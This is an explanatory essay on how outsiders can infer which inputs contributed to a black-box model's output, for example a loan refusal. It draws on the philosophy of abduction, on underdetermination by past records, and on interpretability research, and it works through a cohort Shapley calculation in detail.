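# Inferring which inputs contributed to a black box's output from similar cases

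## What does it mean to say that an input contributed to an output?

Predictive systems take in facts about a case and return a score or a verdict. Banks use them to assess loan applications, and some courts get risk scores for defendants from them. The people affected by the output, and the auditors who check it, can often see the inputs and the output but not how the system got from one to the other. To work out which facts made the difference, they can look at how the same system treated similar cases. Whether they should believe the answer depends partly on what "made the difference" means, which is not fully settled.

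A loan applicant earns 48,000 a year and has held the same job for six years. She missed a credit-card payment last spring, and her debts are above the bank's limit. The bank's program refuses her, and she wants to know why.

The program is a *black box* to her because she can see its output but can't see its workings, or wouldn't understand them if she could. Whether a program is a black box depends on who is asking, since an engineer at the bank may be able to read the code. But reading the code may not be enough to understand it. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) counts a system as opaque when people find it difficult or impossible to understand the logic behind its individual predictions, and this can be true even of code that anyone may read.

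A *feature* is a recorded property of an application, such as income or missed payments. An *input* is something the program actually received. The two can differ, because a bank's files may hold a postcode that nobody passed to the program, and the program may have received a credit score that appears in no file the applicant can get. Her application is the *target case*, the one whose output somebody wants to explain. The *record* is the fixed set of past applications, with their features and the program's verdicts.

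A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the output, from a method separate from the system that produced the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that such methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. One kind of post-hoc explanation is *feature attribution*, which states how much each feature contributed to an output, usually as a number. The applicant's might give minus 30 points for the missed payment, minus 15 for debts, and plus 10 for income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attribution from causal effect and from explanation in general, which also includes examples and rules. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen comparison group, and those numbers are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state.

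The applicant wants to know why the model refused the loan when it could have approved it. Watson puts the question more generally as why a model gave one output rather than some alternative. This is different from asking whether missed payments cause people to default on loans. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023), which also uses a lending example, separates three things that a feature's "importance" can mean: changing the feature might change the real outcome, dropping it from the model might make the predictions less accurate, or changing it might change the prediction. The paper aims to measure the third, with good reason, since a model may put heavy weight on a feature that has no effect on repayment, and a refused applicant would want to know that.

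### Reading, depending and predicting

The word "used" is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose the applicant asks whether the program used her postcode. She could mean that the program read it, that a different postcode would change the verdict for at least some applicant, or that knowing the postcode helps to predict the verdict. In many simple programs all three hold or fail together, which is probably why everyday speech uses one word for them, but it is easy to find cases where only some of them hold.

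Suppose a program computes x1 + x2 − x2, where x1 is an income score and x2 is a number representing the postcode. The program reads the postcode, but changing it would not change the result, because the program adds x2 and then subtracts it.

The same redundancy can be harder to spot in a longer formula. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give an example with five yes-or-no features and four conditions that must all hold. Two of the conditions are "x1, or not x2, or x5" and "not x1, or not x2, or x5". Whether x1 is true or false, one of these holds automatically and the other requires "not x2, or x5". So x1 never affects the output, although it appears in the formula twice. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature *useful* if changing it alone would change the output in at least one case, so x1 is not useful.

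Changing one input at a time can fail to reveal that an output depends on it. Suppose the rule is "x1 or x2", so the program refuses anyone with a missed payment or with debts above the limit, and the applicant has both. She would still be refused if we removed only the missed payment or cleared only the debts. Judged by single changes, neither feature made a difference, yet clearing both would get her the loan. Both are useful in the sense just given, since an applicant with only one of the two problems would get the loan without it.

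A *sufficient reason* deals with this better. It is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. (The technical literature also calls it an "abductive explanation", but this is not abduction in the philosophers' sense.) Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature *relevant* to an output if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. The refused applicant has two sufficient reasons, the missed payment by itself and the debts by itself, so each feature is relevant and neither is necessary. If the program refused only people with both problems, the only sufficient reason would contain both features, and each would be necessary. Mixed cases are fairly common. In their example of a film recommender, the program accepts a 90-minute film from 2005 with a high rating. Duration and rating together are enough to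 fix that verdict, and so are duration and year, which makes duration necessary and the other two features relevant but not necessary.

So for the same program and applicant, the missed payment contributed if contributing means being relevant, but not if it means being necessary.

Mase and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to reason from effect to cause. Asking what a higher income would do starts from a cause and looks for its effect, whereas asking why the program refused this loan starts from an effect and looks for its causes, of which there may be many. They compare it to an election that a candidate lost by 10,000 votes, in which ten issues, singly or in combination, swung more votes than the margin. One of those issues cost her 11,000 votes, and blaming it for the loss would seem fair to someone who didn't know about the other nine.

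How much an input contributed also depends on who else is in the data. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with measles. Suppose that, in each of two populations, exposure to the virus gives an unimmunised person a 90 per cent chance of catching measles and an immunised person a 3 per cent chance, while unexposed people have no chance. In a population where almost nobody is immune or exposed, exposure is the feature that matters, because immunity changes nothing for someone who stays unexposed. In a population where almost everyone is both immune and exposed, immunity matters more, because losing it raises the risk from 3 per cent to 90, while avoiding exposure only lowers it from 3 per cent to zero.

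An input can help predict an output even if the program never reads it and the output doesn't depend on it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a short example, a function of X1 and X2 that just returns X1. If the two inputs are correlated, some attribution methods still give X2 a share of the credit, because X2 carries information about X1. At the bank, this would be a program that reads only income, in a city where the rich live in certain postcodes. Someone who knew only an applicant's postcode could guess the program's decisions better than chance.

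An output can also depend on an input that doesn't predict it on its own. Suppose a program refuses an applicant when exactly one of two warning flags is set, and each flag is set half the time, independently of the other. Knowing both flags is enough to predict the decision, but knowing only one leaves the chance of refusal at 50%, even though flipping that flag would always reverse the decision.

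Whether an input helps to predict an output depends on what else one already knows. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls importance "inherently subjective" but reports a consensus that it should at least be related to predictive power. One of its axioms is that a feature counts as important only if it adds predictive information that the other features lack. The paper is about predicting real outcomes, but the axiom also applies to predicting a program's verdicts. The postcode helps someone who knows nothing else, but adds nothing for someone who already knows the income, because the program reads only the income.

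### What the person asking can see

A person's access to a system determines which of these senses they can check. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) distinguish between having a program's code, being able to run experiments on it, and having only observations of its past behaviour.

An analyst with access to the internals can see what the computation reads, but outsiders often lack that access. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that the proprietary interfaces of language models don't give access to gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or to attention weights, which set how strongly the model draws on each part of a text. Even full access wouldn't settle every question about contribution. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve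 their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a complicated function generally has no unique "true internal reason" to discover, even for experts who take the function apart, and no mathematically unique way to say how much each feature contributed. That seems right, and the "or" rule is a simple example, because people can know exactly how it works and still disagree about how much each input contributed.

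*Query access* is the ability to submit new inputs to the black box and see its outputs. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) assumes query access and requires no knowledge of the model's structure or parameters. An applicant with query access could resubmit her application with the missed payment removed and everything else the same. If the verdict flips, she has shown with a single pair of applications that the output depends on missed payments. If it doesn't flip, she can conclude much less, as the "or" rule shows. In Watson's medical example, a model diagnoses a patient named Jack with a rare disease. If the model no longer gives that diagnosis when Jack's heart rate is lowered and the rest of his data is unchanged, his heart rate was causally responsible for the diagnosis.

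Often nobody can query the system, and only a record of past cases is available. Watson also allows for comparing Jack with another real patient who is medically similar but got a different diagnosis. This is weaker evidence than an altered copy of Jack, because a real patient will seldom differ from him in only one respect, and may differ in something that nobody recorded. Mase and colleagues, for example, worked with published data on COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. They had its predictions but no access to the program. Of the eight attribution methods they compared, only their own could run on such data.

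A record directly shows which features go along with refusals, so it can be used to predict them. Inferring what the refusals depend on takes a further step, and two cases from Datta and colleagues show how much association and dependence can differ. In both, a retailer sends out advertisements for baby products. In the first, it picks customers by purchases that have nothing to do with pregnancy. In the second, it picks customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy, then masks the pattern by adding enough non-pregnant customers, chosen because they were unlikely to look at the advertisements anyway. Neither mailing list shows any association with pregnancy, but in the second case the retailer is acting on a prediction of it. Datta and colleagues doubt that measuring associations from outside could easily distinguish the two cases, and they examine the code instead.

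### From an output to something that would explain it

The applicant with nothing but a record has to reason from what she sees to something that would account for it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this *abduction*, and in a 1903 lecture, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he gave it a form that is close to this:

> We observe a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be expected.
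> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the refusal, which is surprising because people with her income and job history mostly get their loans. A is the hypothesis that the program counts a missed payment heavily. If A is true, a refusal is expected, so she has reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce claimed only that we assert such a conclusion "problematically or conjecturally". He thought a weak argument was still logical, as long as nobody presents it as strong.

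The schema would be a fallacy if it were read as a proof. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Rain would wet the lawn, but so would a sprinkler.

The schema doesn't supply the hypothesis either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. Frankfurt added that any number of hypotheses may account for the same fact. The applicant's refusal, for example, would be expected if debts carried heavy weight, but also if a clerk had made a typing error in the income field. Peirce's schema gives her a reason to suspect each of these but no way to choose between them, and according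 to the entry, his writings on abduction contain no notion of a *best* explanation.

The notion of *inference to the best explanation* comes from Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper *The Inference to the Best Explanation*. It means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. The conclusion is justified only if one can reject the rivals. A better explanation is presumably one that is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc or able to explain more; Harman lists these considerations without analysing them. One of his examples is trust in a witness. We infer that the witness says something because he believes it, and that he believes it because he saw it happen. Our trust weakens if another explanation comes up, for instance that he has a lot to gain from being believed. The same applies to our trust in a loan officer who tells an applicant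 that the missed payment was the reason for the decision.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, fit the two accounts together as stages, with Peirce mostly concerned with generating hypotheses and Harman with selecting among them. There is a further difference worth keeping. As *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out, Harman was after *warranted* inference, and scientists often propose an explanation first and deal with its rivals in later experiments. The applicant can likewise arrive at "it was the missed payment" by abduction well before she is justified in believing it. (Philosophers also dispute whether being the best explanation anyone has considered is good enough.)

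In deduction, by contrast, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If the program refuses everyone with a missed payment, and the applicant has one, then it refuses her. Induction, or generalising from instances, relies on frequencies and gives no such guarantee. If the program refused 96 of the last 100 applicants with a missed payment, it will probably refuse the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the appeal to explanation distinguishes abduction from induction. Abduction may also use statistics, but it goes beyond them to a hypothesis about why things are as they are. New information can undermine that hypothesis without showing any earlier premise to be false. Suppose the applicant learns that a fault made the program refuse everyone that afternoon. It is still true that she missed a payment and that people with missed payments are refused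 more often, but she now has little reason to think her missed payment contributed to the refusal.

Harman went further and held that any warranted generalisation from instances is itself an inference to the best explanation. We may pass from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs" only when the general claim explains the observations better than its rivals do, and one rival is that somebody arranged the sample. If every applicant with a missed payment in the files we examined was refused, that may be because the program refuses such people or because of how somebody chose the files.

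## Why is an explanation of a black box an inference and not a report?

If the bank's program logged the conditions that triggered each refusal, the applicant could ask for her entry and read a report of why she was refused. Without a log, she has to infer the reason from what the program did in her case and in others, and her inference can be wrong even if every file is accurate.

No single work seems to contain the whole argument that an explanation of a black box is an inference and not a report, so the version here is a reconstruction, though several of its parts come from the works named below. A "used" feature is one that the output depends on.

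1. The person asking has only a record, which gives the features and the output of each past case.
2. Suppose a set of features tells apart all cases with different outputs, so that no two cases agree on every feature in the set and still differ in output. Then some rule that looks only at those features reproduces the record exactly.
3. A record usually has several such sets, and some of them may have no feature in common.
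4. A black box that used none of the recorded features could have produced the same record.
5. So several incompatible accounts of which features the black box used all fit the record.
6. Anyone who picks one of these accounts is therefore relying on something besides the record, such as an assumption about which rules are plausible.

We can prove premise 2 by sorting the cases into groups that have the same value for every feature in the set. All the cases in a group have the same output, so the rule can give each case its group's output. The rule can return anything for combinations of values that never came up.

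### Four loans

A very small record is enough to show the problem.

| Row | Income | Home | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | owner | approved |
| 2 | high | owner | approved |
| 3 | low | renter | refused |
| 4 | low | renter | refused |

At least three rules reproduce the record exactly. One is to approve people with high incomes, another (the tenure rule) is to approve home owners, and a third (the row rule) is to approve rows 1 and 2 and refuse rows 3 and 4. Income had nothing to do with the verdicts if the black box used the tenure rule, and neither income nor tenure did if it used the row rule. The row rule is possible in practice, even though it looks like a cheat, because a program that looks up earlier staff decisions by application number would work this way.

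Even without row numbers, four rules fit the record. Income and tenure have four combinations, and the record gives the verdict for only two of them. A rule could accept or reject high-income renters, and could accept or reject low-income owners, so four rules are possible: the income rule, the tenure rule, a rule that requires both, and a rule that accepts either. In general, with d yes-or-no features and m different combinations on record, 2^(2^d − m) rules fit. With ten features and 500 combinations on record, 524 combinations have no recorded verdict, and the number of rules that fit has 158 digits.

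More loans of the same kind wouldn't help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the general form of this point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for something hidden, here the program's rule. The observations have a distribution p(o), and a theory about the hidden part adds q(z | o), the probability of each rule given the observations. Whatever q is, summing p(o)q(z | o) over all the rules gives back p(o). So one analyst can put 90 per cent on the income rule and another 10 per cent, and both will expect the same files. A million more files on high-income owners and low-income renters would give neither analyst a reason to change that probability.

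If the record included a high-income renter whom the program approved, it would refute both the tenure rule and the rule that requires high income and home ownership. Records can rule out some explanations, but they seldom leave only one. The row rule fits any record in which every case has its own number. And if a set of features is enough to distinguish the cases, so is any larger set that contains it.

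Sufficient reasons have the same problem. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) distinguishes an explanation that is correct from one that the person asking *knows* to be correct. We can always find a sufficient reason for an output if a system has visible workings and finitely many possible inputs, but not always for a black box. Suppose we know that the program behind the approval in row 1 uses only income and tenure. The sufficient reason is high income under the income rule, owning a home under the tenure rule, and the two together under the rule that requires both. Under the rule that accepts either, each is a sufficient reason by itself. No answer is right under all four rules, so nobody with only this record can know a sufficient reason for the approval, even though one exists.

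### If the program used none of the features

A program can produce outputs without using any recorded feature, and it can do so in at least four ways.

The black box might give everyone the same answer. The four loans rule this out because their verdicts differ, but an applicant who has only her own refusal letter can't rule it out. A lawyer whose clients all came to her because the bank had turned them down can't either.

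The black box might decide at random. A fair coin would produce the four verdicts in the table one time in 16. If the verdicts on 40 loans matched income just as exactly, the chance would be about one in a trillion, so a long record makes pure chance hard to believe. But this assumes that the analyst chose income before seeing the verdicts. Suppose the files also hold 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss. Each has a one-in-eight chance of matching the four verdicts exactly, either directly or in reverse, so an analyst who searches all 20 has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one match.

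Something like this has happened with real methods. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. Across 300 film reviews, some of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons removes this result, but the paper also describes harder cases that need a comparison with a randomised network. A network with random weights still responds to its input, so it isn't quite a program that uses no feature, but the result does show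 that a method can return an explanation when there is no relevant mechanism to find. The paper's position, which is close to step 6, is that people infer explanations from limited observations, under assumptions they ought to state.

The program might look up the case number. A longer record does nothing against this possibility, however many loans it contains.

Finally, it might rely on something that nobody recorded, such as a score from a credit bureau. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) warns that if a black box tracks an omitted variable, a method may label a correlated input "important" in its place. A standard formula, which Mukundan and colleagues use for a different purpose, gives the size of the error. Suppose the program's output is β₁ times income plus β₂ times the credit score, and the record lacks the credit score. A straight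 line fitted to output against income will then have the slope

β₁ + β₂ × Cov(income, credit score) / Var(income).

Suppose the program doesn't use income, so β₁ is zero, and adds half a point for each point of credit score. If people's credit scores rise by four points on average for every extra thousand of income, the slope on income is two points per thousand, and income appears to have a steady weight even though the program doesn't use it.

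The applicant can reasonably dismiss the possibility that the bank flipped a coin, because a bank that lent at random would lose money. Statistical tests can also measure how unlikely a match would be if no feature mattered. But her knowledge of banks comes from outside the record, and a test that shows chance is an unlikely explanation doesn't rule out the credit bureau.

### What more access would settle

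This assumes that she has only a record. With query access, she could submit a made-up application from a high-income renter. The income rule would approve it and the tenure rule would refuse it, so one query would distinguish them. Adding a second query, for a low-income owner, would distinguish all four rules. She could test for the row rule by resubmitting row 3 under a new number, and for a coin by submitting the same application 20 times.

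These results are hardly inferences, since a flipped verdict directly shows that the verdict depends on what was changed, as long as the program always treats identical applications alike. Showing that a feature never matters is much harder, because 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion possible applications, and the feature might matter in only a few of them.

Even if the applicant has tried every combination and knows the whole rule, she may be unable to say why the program refused her. Suppose the program accepts anyone who has a high income or owns a home, and she has a low income and rents. A higher income alone would have got her the loan, and so would owning her home, so knowing the rule doesn't settle whether the reason was her income, her renting, or both.

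This is again the difficulty of reasoning from effect to cause. The statistician Paul Holland distinguished the *effects of causes*, which queries can reveal, from the *causes of effects*, which she is asking about. According to Mase and colleagues, Holland thought statistics was better suited to the effects of causes. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), Dawid and Musio object to the common practice of treating both problems with essentially the same tools. One legal question they discuss is whether taking Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, caused a patient's diabetes.

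Cases like that are hard even with a single suspected cause. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that the best possible data on a drug's effects generally give only a range for the probability that it caused a particular patient's illness. Suppose a huge trial finds that 20 in every 100 people who take a drug fall ill, against 10 in every 100 who don't. The 10 who would have fallen ill anyway may all be among the 20, in which case the drug caused half of the illnesses. Or the drug may have protected those 10 and made 20 other people ill, in which case it caused all of them. We can't learn from the trial which happened, because nobody both takes the drug and doesn't take it. So the probability that the drug caused the illness of a patient who took it is between 50 and 100 per cent.

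An applicant who can query the program can submit the same application with and without the missed payment. If the program isn't random, comparing the two outputs shows whether the missed payment made a difference. An applicant who has only a record of decisions can't make this comparison, so she is in much the same position as a patient, who can't be observed both with and without a treatment.

Even with query access, someone still has to choose among several causes. As Mase and colleagues point out, this means deciding which changes, single or joint, deserve attention. A cause can also be the effect of an earlier one. If the applicant's income is low because she changed jobs in the spring, we could just as well name the job change. Attribution methods make these choices in their definitions, so Mase and colleagues don't expect a contest to find the best method, as it might if the true attributions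 were known. Choosing among causes may not even be an inference, since people could agree on every fact about the program and still choose differently. The applicant may care most about income because she can change it by next year, while a regulator may care most about renting because of who rents.

If we can see inside a short program, reading its code may be enough to explain it. For a neural network, internal access can settle questions about mechanism that no amount of querying could. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network whose units feed back into one another with a chain that passes signals one way. At a chosen delay, the two respond to every input with exactly the same probabilities, so experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the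 correct mechanism after about 17 trials.

Their theory also covers the cases in between. Let D* be the average information per trial for distinguishing the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. Establishing the claim with an error rate of α then takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. At a 5 per cent error rate and a D* of 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. A loan record containing only high-income owners and low-income renters has a D* of zero for the claim that the program uses income and not tenure, whether it covers four loans or four million.

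Seeing everything inside a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is yes. They then searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of which logical steps its units carried out. None of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one such interpretation.

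He and colleagues, by contrast, certified 220 of 223 claims about the insides of much larger language models. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues typically claim that at least one set of components, up to a given size, carries a piece of information, which can be true even if several different sets do.

### Three responses

One response is to keep looking for the true mechanism, as researchers do in *mechanistic interpretability*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this field aims to explain how a model "transforms and combines" information across its layers to produce behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the field as a kind of scientific realism that seeks the one true algorithm, and doubts that this is the right goal. Networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, in which case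 no single pathway is *the* mechanism. The paper prefers to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the system. The results of Méloux and colleagues support that view, at least for small networks, though targeted experiments on the internals can still rule out some candidate mechanisms. None of this helps an applicant who has no access to the bank's program.

Another response is to require only that an explanation match the black box's recorded outputs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* holds that a scientific theory need not be true about things nobody can observe. It must be *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all the observations, and people may choose between adequate theories by how useful they are. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply this to predictive systems in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. Their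 "theory" is a simple, readable model that must match the black box on every recorded case, together with a procedure for revising it and documentation that outsiders can check. They do not claim that it captures the black box's true reasoning.

The demonstration uses a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. The theory is a set of rules, each of which gives ranges for a few measurements and assigns a class to any animal within those ranges. At first, each rule may use three measurements. If two animals agree on those measurements but the network puts them in different classes, no rule using only those measurements can fit both, so the algorithm allows one more measurement and rebuilds the theory. This applies premise 2, which requires the chosen features to distinguish all cases with different outputs.

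For the four loans, the income rule and the tenure rule are both adequate, and the bank's auditor may use whichever is more convenient until a high-income renter appears. The row rule is also adequate, which is less welcome. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, an earlier version of the project by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, also required a theory to predict unseen cases well, and the row rule would fail that test. The 2026 version does not require any guarantee about unseen cases, so usefulness is the only ground for objecting to the row rule.

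Both versions also need information from outside the record. They use LIME to decide which measurements a rule may use. LIME submits thousands of slightly altered copies of a case to the black box and fits a simple model to the outputs. The earlier paper explains that matching the black box's predictions is no reason to believe that a model shares the black box's reasoning, and it uses LIME to provide a reason. But LIME's scores are also estimates, and they depend on choices such as how far to alter the copies. The 2026 paper is more careful and treats the scores as further observations for the theory to match.

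Constructive empiricism seems right for an auditor who needs a working summary she can correct. It is less satisfying for the applicant, who wanted to know whether her missed payment counted. She would learn only that a rule that includes missed payments fits the cases seen so far.

A third group of authors would give up explaining black boxes after the fact, at least where the stakes are high, and use models that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019. Babic and Cohen (2023) make the legal case in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, where they compare a post-hoc explanation to a guess about why a friend is late for a film. His partner suggests a work emergency. That could explain the delay, but so could heavy traffic, and the suggestion doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy his ticket.

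Their main example is an invented law school that admits students on a test score and a grade average. A neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants, and a simple weighted sum makes 9. A straight-line approximation to the network works well for applicants with test scores near 165. At 175, it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. A student who relied on this explanation would still be rejected, whereas she could calculate the exact average she needed from the weighted sum.

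*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that one that often disagrees with it can't be trusted. The paper also notes that the explanatory model often depends on different features from the black box, because features are correlated. Even if the two agreed on every real applicant, that wouldn't settle which features mattered. For example, in a town where all the high earners own homes and nobody else does, the income rule and the tenure rule always give the same result.

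Babic and Cohen go further and call such explanations "insincere-by-design", partly because different applicants get different ones. That part of their argument is weaker. Where the network's boundary curves, an extra point on the test counts more for some applicants than for others, so two different local explanations can both be correct. The problem is presenting a local approximation as the general rule.

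Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly accept that the explanations are approximations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that they can still produce scientific insight if researchers admit this and test the explanations rigorously. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* answers the "rationalization objection" that a separate system that works quite differently from the original can only rationalise the original's outputs. It replies that we should judge an explanation by whether it helps people understand the system, and that philosophers of science already have accounts of how understanding works.

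Where a readable model is nearly as accurate, as in the law school example, it is hard to see why an institution should use a black box for decisions like these. Its statement of which features count would then be a report in the full sense. Babic and Cohen concede that in some fields, including parts of medicine, the readable model will be less accurate and someone will have to weigh the loss. Their advice is also advice for institutions. An applicant who already holds a refusal from a black box can only treat each explanation as a hypothesis and try to test it. (The bank might instead defend the refusal by pointing to similar past decisions, which wouldn't require it to know how the program reached the verdict.)

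### Who does the inferring?

If an explanation is an inference, we can ask whether the explanation method performs it. In *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022) think that current methods are still far from giving human-like answers to "why" questions. They regard these methods as inductive and would like a later generation to perform abduction.

A method that outputs "minus 30 for the missed payment" has applied a fixed formula to some data. It hasn't considered other explanations, such as a clerk mistyping the income or a credit-bureau score that nobody recorded, so it arguably hasn't performed abduction as Peirce or Harman describes it. If anyone performs abduction, it is the applicant, when she decides whether the number is good evidence that the missed payment led to her refusal.

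*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) presents its method as support for the decision-maker's own abductive reasoning. The method builds a small network of probabilistic links between the features and the output around the target case, then identifies the features that, once known, make all the others uninformative about the output. If the network's most likely class differs from the black box's output, this is, according to the paper, a sign that the case lies close to the black box's decision boundary. The output there may be right or wrong, and the decision-maker still has to work out which.

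## How are similar cases turned into an attribution?

Suppose the bank's program approved 70 per cent of past applicants overall, but only 20 per cent of those who had missed a payment. Learning that the applicant missed a payment lowers her expected chance of approval by 50 points, so we might attribute minus 50 points to that feature. The same comparison for debts above the limit might give minus 40. These already add up to minus 90, but her refusal is only 70 points below the average. People who miss payments often have large debts too, so comparing one feature at a time counts some of the same applicants twice.

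A *model-free method* computes attributions from the record alone, without querying the black box. It needs a rule for dividing up the 70 points, and the published methods use quite different rules.

### Narrowing the record

In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) proposed *cohort Shapley*, which measures how the average output changes as we narrow the recorded cases, feature by feature, to those like the target.

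Somebody first has to decide, for each feature, which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes-or-no feature, similar usually means equal. For income, it could mean within 5,000 of the target's, within 10 per cent of it, or in the same band. Under the 10 per cent rule, 45,000 counts as similar if the target earns 50,000, but 50,000 doesn't if the target earns 45,000, because 10 per cent of 45,000 is only 4,500. Bands don't have this asymmetry, but they separate people who earn almost the same if a boundary falls between their incomes.

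The *cohort* for a set of features is all recorded cases similar to the target on every feature in the set, whatever their other features are. If the set is missed payments and income, the applicant's cohort contains everyone who missed a payment and earns about what she does, with or without large debts. If the set is empty, the cohort is the whole record. No cohort is empty, because the target is similar to itself.

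The value of a set of features u, written v(u), is the average output over its cohort. The value of the empty set is therefore the average over the whole record, and the value of all the features together is the average over the cases most like the target.

To divide the difference between those two averages among the features, Mase and colleagues use a formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a team has produced among its members, given what every smaller team would have produced. Let the members join one at a time, note how much the total rises as each one joins, and average these rises over all possible orders. A member's average rise is its *Shapley value*. Here the features are the members, and a feature joins when we narrow the cohort by it. With d features, the share of feature j is

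φ_j = (1/d) × Σ [v(u with j) − v(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|)

The sum runs over every set u that lacks feature j, |u| is the number of features in u, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of sets of that size that lack j.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole amount, which here is v(all features) − v(no features).
- *Dummy*: a member who never changes the value of any team gets nothing.
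- *Symmetry*: two members who always change the value by the same amount get equal shares.
- *Additivity*: if we add two games together, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Mase and colleagues (2023) find the dummy and symmetry axioms compelling and additivity more debatable, though additivity is useful in practice. It lets an auditor add up attributions over all the applicants from one district, for example, or subtract the attributions for the program's predictions from those for the actual outcomes to see which features are associated with its errors.

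The axioms govern only how to divide the values once we have them. As Mase and colleagues point out, the important differences among Shapley-based methods come from the choice of v. Efficiency also guarantees slightly less than it seems to, because if the fully narrowed cohort includes anyone besides the applicant, the shares explain that cohort's average rather than her own output. Anything that sets her apart from people whose records look the same, such as an unrecorded credit score, gets no share.

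### Eight cases, then seven

Mase and colleagues work through a record of eight cases, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features. The black box computes x1 − 2·x2 and ignores x3. The target is (0, 0, 0), whose output is 0. The table lists every cohort and its average, both for the full record and for the record without the case (1, 1, 0), whose output is −1.

| Similar to the target on | Outputs in the cohort | Average, all eight cases | Average without (1, 1, 0) |
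|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (whole record) | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| x1 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 | −1 |
| x2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 0, −2, 1, −1 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| x1 and x2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0, −2 | −1 | −1 |
| x2 and x3 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all eight cases, narrowing by x1 lowers the average by 1/2, narrowing by x2 raises it by 1, and narrowing by x3 doesn't change it, regardless of the order in which we narrow. The attributions are therefore −1/2, 1 and 0, and they add up to 1/2, the amount by which the target's output exceeds the average. The attribution to x1 is negative, even though its coefficient is positive, because the target has the low value of x1.

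Now take out (1, 1, 0), perhaps because that combination is impossible. There are six orders in which to add three features. In two of them x3 comes first, and it moves the average from −3/7 to −1/3, a rise of 2/21. In the other four it comes after x1, after x2 or after both, and the table shows no change in any of these. So

φ₃ = (1/6) × (2/21 + 2/21 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 2/63

or about 0.03. The same procedure gives −139/252 for x1 and 239/252 for x2, and the three shares add up to 3/7.

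The black box still ignores x3. But in the smaller record, no case with x3 = 0 has both x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so learning that x3 is 0 tells us something about the other two features. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns features that never move a *cohort average*, and x3 now moves one. (Whether an unused feature ought to get a share is a separate dispute.)

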